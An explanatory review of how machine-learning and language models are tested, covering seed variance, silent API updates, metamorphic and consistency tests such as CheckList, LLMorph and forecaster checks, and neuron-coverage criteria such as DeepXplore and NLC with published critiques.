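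Jordan multiplied a single starting parameter of a network by 1.001 and changed nothing else, including the random seed. After full training, the networks with and without this change disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. So even with a fixed seed, any small change to the data or the software can have the same effect as a new seed.

### Seeds in fine-tuned language models

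Jordan found a second exception in fine-tuning. Across 1,000 fine-tunings of the larger version of BERT on a small dataset, the real standard deviation was 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller version.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model repeatedly with the same recipe, changing only the seed. Scores varied between runs by roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error of the 1,000-question benchmark. Independent errors cannot produce a spread wider than the sampling error, so the models really did differ. The project had previously compared recipes by differences smaller than this variation between runs.

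Models trained alike can also differ in safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. A developer who tested only the lower-scoring version would have underestimated how harmful the other was. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that such comparisons are rare for large models because each fine-tuning run is expensive.

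### New versions and silent updates

A retrained model can be more accurate on average and still make many new errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips, which are questions that the old version answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. From the small open model Qwen2.5 to its successor, Qwen3, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, rose by 2.1 points. But Qwen3 missed 365 (29.3%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, while correctly answering about 430 that Qwen2.5 had missed. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8k, only 2.6% of Qwen2.5's correct answers flipped.

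Some of the lost MMLU-Pro answers were probably lucky guesses, since the models had to answer without reasoning first and flips were more common where the old version had been unsure. A business that relied on those answers would still have noticed the loss. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would predict the flips, such as the new model's confidence, but no signal worked best across all tasks and updates. Testers need to rerun the cases that the old version passed, as programmers do after changing a program.

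They can do this only if they know that the model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. The name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one in the safety report. Even if a company keeps the same parameters, it can change the standing instructions, safety filters or numerical precision, and each of these can change the answers.

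Outsiders can detect some changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to possible next words or word fragments. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over repeated requests. In experiments it could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. The method works only where the provider reveals these probabilities, which 23% of the services on one large marketplace did. It also doesn't show whether a change made the answers worse, so a detection is a reason to rerun the stress tests.

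Abraham and Bucknall propose that a provider should have to run a full new evaluation after a large shift in capabilities or refusals, update its documentation after a smaller drift on a fixed set of prompts, and log a notice after changing a component such as a filter. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and warn that providers could tune their models to the fixed prompts while behaviour drifts on other prompts.

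## Tests that check stated properties of the output

Testers who rerun their stress tests after every update soon run short of labelled examples. Property-based testing, borrowed from ordinary software testing, removes most of the need for labels.

### Rules that need no right answer

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, considered a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can easily tell whether the reported route is the shortest. But if every link runs in both directions, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. The tester swaps the two points, runs the program again and compares the distances. If they differ, at least one is wrong. Chen and colleagues wrote a faulty version that could replace a short distance with a longer one, and showed that swapping the points exposes the error.

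A rule like this is a metamorphic relation. It has a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs:

if R_in(x, x′) holds, then R_out(f(x), f(x′)) must hold,

where f is the system under test. In the route example, x′ is x with its end points swapped, and R_out requires equal distances. A pair of inputs that satisfies R_in but breaks R_out is a violation.

Claessen and Hughes (2000) presented *QuickCheck*, a tool that checks properties of Haskell programs. The programmer writes a property as a short function, and QuickCheck tries it on many random inputs. For example, one property is that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. A property can concern one input or several, so metamorphic relations are one kind of property.

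### CheckList

Random lists are easy to produce, but random letters almost never make a sentence. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, offered testers of language systems a method and software tool called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid. Its rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, handling of names, the order of events and resistance to typos. Its columns are three types of test, shown here with examples for a system that rates text as positive, negative or neutral:

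- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. "I didn't love the food" should come out negative. Google's commercial service failed on 76.4% of sentences of this kind.
- An invariance test changes something that should not matter. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline should leave the rating alone. Google's service failed 20.8% of the time.
- A directional test changes the input in a way that should push the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its rating more positive. Google's service failed 34.6% of the time.

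Only the first type of test needs labels, and templates reduce the work of labeling. With three negations, four verbs and five things, the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 sentences, and the tester labels them all negative at once. A language model can suggest words for a slot. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative. The invariance and directional tests work on real tweets without labels. Both allow for small changes in the model's output. An invariance test, for example, fails only if the predicted class changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1.

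In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on film reviews. The table gives failure rates in percent for some of the tests.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentence with a plainly positive or negative adjective | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
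| Place name changed | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Negative phrase added | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

The commercial services mostly did worse than the research models, although their makers advertised them for social media and customers had been reporting errors for years. Ordinary test sets had missed the problem because a long review usually contains other clues to the writer's opinion, which the templates leave out. Even a test on only the film reviews that contained a negation would have found little wrong, since BERT was 91.5% accurate on them and RoBERTa 93.9%.

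These figures don't estimate how often customers encountered a wrong rating. Ribeiro and colleagues chose to report tests with high failure rates, and few customers write sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". All five systems are also long out of date.

### Whether CheckList helps people find bugs

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on two groups of people. First they spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's service, which already tested its model on public benchmarks and on its own sets for negation and emojis. The team thought up roughly 30 tests, had time to write about 20, and found many bugs they had not known about. Their new ideas included testing hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and implied negation, as in "I wish it was good". The session had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this came from CheckList and how much from five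 hours of concentrated testing.

The second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with experience of language systems each had two hours to test a BERT model that predicts whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked without guidance, six got the list of capabilities, and six got both the list and the template software.

| Group | Tests written | Examples per test | Bugs worth investigating |
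|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list. Templates produced about 40 times as many examples but led to less than one extra bug per person, a difference too small to be reliable with six people per group. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found themselves, but a newcomer who rated them again reached nearly the same totals.

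Writing good templates remains slow. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTestForge*, say it takes about an hour to write five to seven templates covering one or two capabilities, and they use language models to write them instead. The resulting tests exposed errors in about 31% of cases for sentiment analysis. The framework checks each label by taking a vote among several models, and corrects the label if the vote disagrees with it. This saves labour, but if most of the voting models make the same error, the test could end up with the wrong label.

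*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the properties to test from the safety claims that developers publish about their own models. Its framework selects the claims that a tester can check by prompting the model, matches each with prompts from existing benchmarks, and then varies those prompts. If a varied prompt produces behaviour that contradicts a claim, the tester can cite that claim as the property the model violated.

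### Half a million tests on three language models

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) studied how well metamorphic relations work on language models in general. They went through 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined relations for language tasks, and collected 191 relations covering 24 tasks. Most require the output to stay the same after a change to the input, such as a typo or a paraphrase. Others require the output to change, for instance when a negation is added.

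A tool called LLMorph implements 36 of the relations. It changes an existing input according to the relation, gives both versions to the model and compares the answers. Ordinary code makes simple changes, such as adding spaces, and a language model makes harder ones, such as paraphrases. Where answers are free text, a smaller model scores their similarity, and answers that score above 0.8 count as the same.

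In a test from *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), the LLMorph tool gave GPT-4o the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and asked which geological features glaciers form. The model was instructed to use only that information and to answer "unknown" if it could not tell. GPT-4o answered "unknown", which is correct because the sentence describes where glaciers form, not what they form. When the tool added random spaces to the input, the model answered "cirque". LLMorph reported the changed answer as a violation, without needing the correct answer.

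The main experiment used three models: a November 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. Cho and colleagues drew 1,000 inputs for each of four tasks and ran 561,267 tests, each comparing a model's outputs for an original input and an altered version of it. On average, 18% of the tests violated the expected relation between the two outputs. GPT-4 had the lowest violation rate, 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, 21%. The rate differed more between tasks than between models. It was 12% for answering questions about a passage and 32% for identifying the relation between two people or things.

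The choice of relation mattered most, with failure rates ranging from 0% to 80%. The highest rate came from swapping the two names in a one-way relationship. A model that labels Ann's relationship to Beth as "mother" should label Beth's relationship to Ann as "daughter", but the models usually failed to do this. One of the lowest rates came from the rule that if one sentence implies a second and the second implies a third, the model should not call the first and third contradictory. This rule is easy to obey because it forbids only one of three possible answers. The 18% average therefore depends heavily on which 36 relations the testers picked, and it is not a general failure rate for these models.

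### When the rule is wrong

Relations about language usually have exceptions, unlike the relation for squaring a number, x² = (−x)², which holds for every number. For example, a tester might assume that replacing a word with a more general one leaves a conclusion unchanged. "My car has four wheels" implies that the speaker owns a car. If "car" is changed to "vehicle" in the original sentence but not in the conclusion, the conclusion no longer follows, because the vehicle could be a quad bike. A model that correctly changes its answer would then fail the test.

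Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand, sampling equally from each combination of model, task and relation. About 62% were real failures. The share of false reports ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause of false reports was changing the input too much or too little. For example, a simulated misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. Other false reports came from comparing the answers, as when "son" and "successor" were treated as a disagreement even though both describe Charles II's relation to Charles I. Earlier studies of language systems reported false-positive rates of up to 57%, so the problem predates large language models.

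If 38% of all violations were false, then the 18% of tests that failed would consist of real failures on about 11% of all tests and false ones on about 7%. This split is rough because the hand-checked sample gave rare and common violations equal weight. But it suggests that false reports could make up a larger share of failures as models improve, because a better model doesn't correct a faulty rule. If a new model cut the real failures from 11% to 2% and the false ones stayed at 7%, more than three-quarters of the reported failures would be false.

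Cho and colleagues reran each of 99,099 failed tests nine times. Counting the first run, 28% failed all ten times and 62% failed at least six times. The researchers concluded that randomness in the models' answers was not a major concern. That seems generous, since the other 38% passed at least half the time, and nobody reran the tests that had passed at first. Repeating the tests also didn't separate real failures from false ones. In the hand-checked sample, 21% of the real failures recurred on every run, compared with 46% of the false reports caused by a bad change to the input. The bad input is the same on every run, so it tends to produce the same false report.

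False reports do less harm when a tester only wants to know whether a system has changed. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) recommends choosing five to ten relations suited to the system, running them whenever the model or prompt changes, and watching for a shift in the failure rate. If the inputs stay the same, a faulty pair is likely to fail both before and after the update, so much of its effect cancels out when the two rates are compared.

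### Newer models and stricter rules

The three models in the LLMorph study were already old by 2026. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with relations that have fewer exceptions. Each test gives the model some premises and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. *LGMT* takes a version of the test written in formal logic, applies a logical law that preserves its meaning, and translates the result back into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird".

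Across 3,091 pairs, the six models' rates of inconsistent answers ranged from 21% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29% for DeepSeek Reasoner, a model built for reasoning. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 27%. It answered 73% of the original questions correctly, but answered both versions correctly in only 57% of pairs. Changes to the premises caused the fewest inconsistencies, 16% on average. Changes to the conclusion, or to the names of things and their properties, caused about twice as many. In one case, a model reasoned correctly about a text summarisation program, then answered "unknown" when abstract symbols replaced the meaningful words. The logic was identical, so the model had evidently been relying on the words.

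Zhou and colleagues put the share of false reports at 1.4%, far below the 38% in the LLMorph sample. Their tests start from formal logic, which probably explains much of the difference, but the audits also differed. In Zhou and colleagues' audit, GPT-5.4 screened 360 violations and people examined only the 54 it flagged, so any faulty translation it missed would have counted as a real failure of the model being tested.

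Recent models pass some tests of this type. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B to judge whether programmers had reorganised code correctly. It then changed the code in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as adding a comment or an extra variable. Both models did about as well as before, and adding comments caused no errors for GPT-5.4 in that run. The result covers six kinds of change, and a model that remembered the benchmark's examples might also have passed.

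### Forecasts that contradict each other

Consistency rules are particularly useful for forecasts, because the correct answer doesn't exist yet. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 70% and, asked separately, gives 45% to the event not happening. The two should add up to 100%, but they total 115%. Whatever the true probability is, the two errors together come to at least 15 percentage points, so at least one forecast is off by 7.5 points or more. This error can be detected before the outcome is known, though the sum doesn't show which forecast is worse.

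Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure such contradictions by the profit that a trader could make from them. They treat each forecast as a price in a market where moving the price of an event from a to b earns ln(b/a) if the event happens and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it doesn't. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which are consistent. If the event happens, the total profit is

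ln(p/0.70) + ln(p/0.55) = ln(p²/0.385).

If it does not happen, the profit is

ln((1 − p)/0.30) + ln((1 − p)/0.45) = ln((1 − p)²/0.135).

The trader's guaranteed profit is largest when the two amounts are equal, which happens at p ≈ 0.628 and gives a profit of about 0.024. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, and forecasts of 50% and 60% yield roughly that much. The measure is stricter near certainty. Forecasts of 99% and 16% also add up to 115%, but they yield a profit of about 0.10, four times the 0.024 above.

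The same calculation works for any logical rule, and the study uses ten. For example, two wordings of one question should get the same probability, and an event cannot be more likely than something it implies. The probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q if P happens, must equal the probability that both happen. The researchers built related questions from forecasting websites and news articles and asked the forecaster each one separately. On the website questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the rewording checks and 41% of the checks on conditional probability.

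Paleka and colleagues tested whether these checks can show which forecasters are accurate before the outcomes are known. They compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. For the conditional-probability check, the correlation was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The set of forecasters was small, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so a check that predicts accuracy among these models may not reliably predict it for a new one.

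Newer forecasters still contradict themselves. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with access to web search. For an event and its negation, the average squared gap between the sum of the two probabilities and 100% was 0.047, about twice the squared gap for the 70% and 45% pair. A language model wrote the related questions, so bad wording could have produced some false reports of contradictions. A second model screened the questions, and the researchers then reviewed 50 groups of each of three types and found no mistakes. The calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5.8% on the share of faulty groups of each type.

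### Consistent answers can still be wrong

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks perfectly, but its answers are uninformative. Language models can also pass by repeating a mistake. Cho and colleagues had labels for their original inputs, so they could count these cases. The model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, and in 27% of tests it was wrong but the relation still held. The metamorphic tests therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers. However, in about 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the relation was violated. Many of these violations were real failures on the altered input, which the existing labels could not have revealed.

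A change in the violation rate therefore doesn't reliably show whether a model has improved or got worse. When Zhou and colleagues asked DeepSeek Reasoner to reason step by step instead of answering directly, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 62% to 72%, but its violation rate also rose, from 21% to 29%. The share of pairs with two wrong but consistent answers fell from 29% to 14%, and in many pairs the model now got one version right and the other wrong. GPT-5.2 changed in the same direction, by smaller amounts.

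Forcing a system to be consistent doesn't reliably make it accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions, much as the trader does. The adjustment made it more consistent on the rules they used, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, a language model without special training removed every contradiction from GPT-5.1's forecasts but made their Brier score 4% worse.

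Yuan and colleagues got better results by training a small model to read all the related forecasts and the reasoning behind each one, then revise the forecasts. The training rewarded both accuracy and consistency. Contradictions fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the rule, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. When the model was given the probabilities without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. If forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but working out which one requires evidence about the event.

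## Neuron coverage from DeepXplore to language models

A tester with a good set of rules can run half a million tests and still not know whether the tests missed part of the system. To check this in ordinary programs, testers measure code coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests run.

Code coverage is almost useless for measuring how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues ran every line of code in each of 15 networks, including image classifiers, driving controllers and malware detectors, with just ten randomly chosen inputs. They proposed counting the neurons that tests activate instead of the lines of code they run.

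### Counting active neurons

A neuron combines the outputs of the previous layer into a single number and passes it on. It is active for an input if that number exceeds a threshold, t. The neuron coverage of a test set T is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

coverage(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|,

where N is the set of all neurons and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x.

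Suppose that a tiny network looks at the brightness of the left half (L) and right half (R) of a picture, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It has four neurons:

| Neuron | Output | Active when the picture is |
|---|---|---|
| A | max(0, L − R) | brighter on the left |
| B | max(0, R − L) | brighter on the right |
| C | max(0, L + R − 1) | bright overall |
| D | max(0, 1 − L − R) | dark overall |

A picture with L = 0.9 and R = 0.3 gives A an output of 0.6 and C an output of 0.2. With a threshold of 0, this picture covers two of the four neurons, or 50%. A second picture, with L = 0.2 and R = 0.4, activates B and D and brings coverage to 100%. With a threshold of 0.5, the two pictures together would cover only A, or 25%.

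The two pictures achieve full coverage, but neither was both dark and brighter on the left, so the tests would miss an error that affects only such pictures. The example that Pei and colleagues use to motivate neuron coverage has the same problem. They imagine a network that mistakes a face for a car when its "nose" and "red" neurons are active together, as they might be for a picture of a clown. But a red car and an ordinary face would activate those neurons separately, so a test set can reach 100% coverage without including a clown.

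Neuron coverage reflects how varied the inputs are. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 46.

### How DeepXplore searches for disagreement

DeepXplore is also the name of the tool that Pei and colleagues built. It uses differential testing, so it needs no labels. The tool starts from an input x that all the networks put in the same class, c. It picks one network, j, to push away from the others, and one neuron, n, that no test has activated yet. It then alters x to increase

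Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁·F_j(x)[c] + λ₂·f_n(x),

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The first term keeps the other networks at their original answer, the second drives network j away from it, and the third activates the neuron. The tester sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

The tool calculates how the total would change if each pixel changed slightly, then moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the total. Training a network uses the same calculus but adjusts the parameters while holding the input fixed. DeepXplore also restricts each step to changes that could happen in the real world, such as darkening the whole image or adding small black rectangles to represent dirt on the lens. When the networks disagree, it saves the image, updates its record of active neurons and moves to the next starting input.

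With 2,000 starting inputs for each network, the tool found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, and finding one took about a second on a laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a bend, but when the image was slightly darker, it turned right, into the guardrail.

The method needs at least two networks that differ enough for it to find inputs on which they disagree. When the training sets of two digit classifiers differed by only one image out of 60,000, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

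It is less clear how much of this success came from neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues ran the search on handwritten digits three times with the coverage term and three times without. With the term, coverage rose by a little over one percentage point and the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. They considered this worthwhile because the images were more diverse, and many disagreements can have the same cause. But they measured diversity by how much each image's pixels differed from those of its starting image. In these runs the tool could only brighten or darken an image, so the extra diversity may be little more than a larger change in brightness.

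### Finer measures of activity

A test set can activate most neurons quickly, so researchers looked for criteria that are harder to satisfy. For k-multisection coverage, the tester runs the training data through the network, records each neuron's lowest and highest output, and divides that range into k equal sections. Coverage is the share of sections, across all neurons, that the tests reach. If a neuron's outputs ran from 0 to 10 in training and k is 10, tests that produce 0.5, 0.7 and 9.2 cover two of its ten sections. Neuron boundary coverage instead counts outputs above the highest or below the lowest value seen in training, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above the highest.

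Surprise coverage scores how unusual an input's pattern of outputs across many neurons is compared with the patterns from the training data. The score is based on either the pattern's estimated likelihood or its distance from the training patterns. These scores have no natural maximum, so the tester chooses one, divides the scale below it into buckets, and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one test. A high share requires a mix of ordinary and unusual inputs.

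Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object that these criteria chop continuous outputs into arbitrary pieces and largely ignore how neurons work together. Their alternative, Neural Coverage or NLC, uses variances and covariances. A neuron's variance measures how widely its output varies across the tests, and the covariance of two neurons measures how much they vary together. For a layer l with m neurons,

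NLC_l = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

where the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. The NLC of the network is the sum over its layers. If a layer has two neurons with variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of −3, its NLC is (4 + 9 + 3 + 3)/4 = 4.75. The tester has no threshold or number of sections to choose.

### Weak links to failures and robustness

Most of the evidence suggests that high neuron coverage does not make a test set good at revealing failures. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues examined whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure for testing networks. According to Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, the 2020 study found that raising coverage can be counterproductive, because it can lead to less natural inputs and even correlate negatively with fault detection.

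*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* reports that one of the surprise criteria tracked the number of faults, counted as groups of similar failures, in only 3 of 30 configurations.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers and attacked each with three methods for producing adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. They retrained each classifier separately on the examples from each attack, which gave them 100 models including the originals. They then measured the same test set's coverage of each model and compared it with the model's CLEVER score, a robustness estimate of how large an input change the model can withstand before its answer changes.

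Neuron coverage had a rank correlation with this score of between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the model with higher coverage in a randomly chosen pair would be the less robust one about 65% of the time. This shows that a developer can't take high coverage as a sign of a robust model. It doesn't show that a test set with higher coverage finds fewer failures, because only the models changed and the test set stayed the same.

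Their second result matters more in practice. Some adversarial examples raised coverage more than others, but retraining on them did not make the models correspondingly more robust. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because retraining can change far more than the answers it was meant to correct.

### Four meanings of "fault"

Whether coverage tracks faults depends on what the tester counts as a fault. The tester can count every misclassified input, which is simplest, or groups of similar ones, as in the 30 configurations above. Most coverage studies have used adversarial examples instead, and Kim and colleagues know of little work on inputs that a network gets wrong without an attack.

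Adversarial examples increase coverage under some criteria but not others. Yuan and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with the PGD algorithm and measured how much coverage the resulting examples added beyond the training data. The examples added 23.2 percentage points of strong neuron activation coverage and no k-multisection coverage, while the ordinary test set added 8.5 points of k-multisection coverage and no strong neuron activation coverage. This follows from the definitions, since the attack pushes neuron outputs beyond the training range and k-multisection coverage counts only outputs inside it. A study that used only one of these criteria would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about coverage and failures from a study that used only the other.

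The criteria that do respond may be responding to the alteration rather than the error. To check this, Yuan and colleagues applied adversarial changes to 1,000 test images without changing the network's answers. With the CW attack, these images added 3.3 points of boundary coverage, while about 49,000 CW images that did change the answers added only 3.9. With another attack, PGD, the harmless changes added nothing, so the problem depends on the attack.

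A fourth option is mutation testing, which deliberately puts faults into the model. Programmers have used this method since the 1970s. A tool makes copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small error, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, excluding those that behave exactly like the original.

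MuNN, a mutation testing tool for neural networks, deletes neurons or changes weights in a trained model. DeepMutation can also mislabel training examples or remove a layer before training. In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) doubt that this is equivalent to classical mutation testing, which assumes that programmers write nearly correct programs with small mistakes. Nobody can say how close a trained network is to the correct version, and developers don't even want a perfect fit to the training data. Some of the mutations are also unrealistic, since training software will not suddenly duplicate a layer. The mistakes that matter most, such as a biased choice of training data, rarely take the form of one small error.

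Another problem is that retraining a network with a new random seed changes some of its answers. If one changed answer were enough to kill a mutant, the tests would also kill a retrained copy of the original network. A tester who retrains the mutants therefore has to train several copies of each version and compare them statistically.

Mutants are still useful because they need not favour inputs that resemble an attack. Kim and colleagues made 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 classifier with a tool that imitates common developer mistakes. The ordinary test set killed 44 of them, and a set with adversarial changes that did not alter the original model's answers killed 46. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such a set reveals fewer faults than the ordinary one and should therefore have lower coverage. The result doesn't support this assumption, though a difference of two mutants doesn't show that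 the adversarial set is better either.

### Coverage as a measure of diversity

The strongest argument for coverage criteria is that they measure the variety of a test set. Variety is useful even if it doesn't predict the number of failures, because a tester who has tried many kinds of input is less likely to have missed an entire category of input.

Yuan and colleagues found that most of the older criteria do this badly on images. They compared the CIFAR-10 test set with two sets of near-duplicates, made by adding random noise to 100 of its images. The table shows how much coverage each set added beyond the training data for one classifier. K-multisection coverage was measured with ten sections per neuron.

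| Test set | k-multisection coverage | NLC |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real test images | 8.9% | 1.03 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 40.0% | 0.05 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 40.5% | 0.47 |

The copies scored more than four times as high as the real images on k-multisection coverage, but NLC ranked the real images first for every classifier tested. The researchers also used the criteria to guide a search that altered images at random and kept an altered image for further changes if it raised coverage. The search produced errors at a higher rate when guided by NLC than when guided by any other criterion, and at a higher rate than unguided changes did.

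Kim and colleagues do not object to the search experiment, but they reject the ranking as a test of coverage criteria. The ranking assumes that the real images are more diverse, which depends on how one measures diversity. A hundred random images can represent a test set quite well. When Kim and colleagues compared patterns of neuron activity, noisy copies of 100 random images came very close to the full test set, while copies of 100 images from a single cluster of similar ones were almost 200 times further away. This somewhat weakens the case for NLC, but k-multisection coverage is still flawed, because a score four times as high for the copies would be unjustified even if they were as diverse as the originals.

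### Tests that lower the score

The more damaging part of the review concerns the arithmetic of NLC. Suppose that two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Now add two tests that produce +5 and −5. The variance falls to

(100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.

Coverage criteria for programs are monotonic, which means that adding a test can never lower them. A line stays covered once a test has run it, and under neuron coverage, a neuron stays covered once a test has activated it. A score that falls when a tester keeps every earlier test and adds two new ones is therefore not monotonic.

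Yuan and colleagues knew about this and proposed updating the score only when a new test would raise it, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100, and adding +5 and −5 doesn't change it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it only to 62.5.

To measure this effect on real data, Kim and colleagues shuffled each test set 20 times and computed NLC for each order. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet the gap was larger, reaching 10.42% for the VGG16 network. A developer comparing two test sets could mistake a difference of this size for an improvement.

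NLC also has no upper bound. Neuron coverage stops at 100%, so a tester can at least set a target and see how far away it is. The CIFAR-10 test set added 1.03 to the NLC of one network and 404 to that of another, and a tester can't tell from either number whether the testing is nearly finished. Yuan and colleagues advise developers to make NLC as large as they can, which is enough for an automated search but not for deciding when to stop.

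Adding up the layers also makes a criterion meant to reflect all of them mostly reflect one, because the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every network that Kim and colleagues examined. Reporting each layer separately would fix this. Kim and colleagues also point out that the sum of covariances can hide how neurons are connected. For example, two layers could each have three neurons, all with a variance of 4. In one layer, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, and so do the second and third. In the other, only the first and third vary together, with a covariance of 2. The entries of the covariance matrix add up to 16 in both layers.

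Kim and colleagues prefer the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume the outputs fill. It is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. The determinant also has a serious weakness, because it is exactly zero if even one neuron never varies or if there are no more tests than neurons in the layer.

Two of the reviewers, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped to invent surprise coverage, one of the criteria that NLC outperformed, but anyone can check the arithmetic, and it is correct. Whether it disqualifies NLC remains open, because the two groups want the number to measure different things. NLC in its original form falls when new tests cluster in the middle, as a measure of spread should, but a measure of progress should never fall when testers do more work. NLC makes more sense for comparing finished test sets than as a coverage criterion.

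### Coverage in language models

Until recently, nearly all of this work concerned image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (October 2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested seven criteria on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their six models included BERT, T5 and a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, all small and old by 2026 standards. Each neuron in such a model produces an output for every word of the input, so the researchers averaged each neuron's outputs over the whole input.

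Their main experiment began with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly. They altered the spelling or wording of each until the model gave a wrong answer. As a control, which many earlier studies lacked, they made a second set with similar alterations that left the model's answer unchanged. For example, one model judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed its answer, but changing "How" to "Htow" did not.

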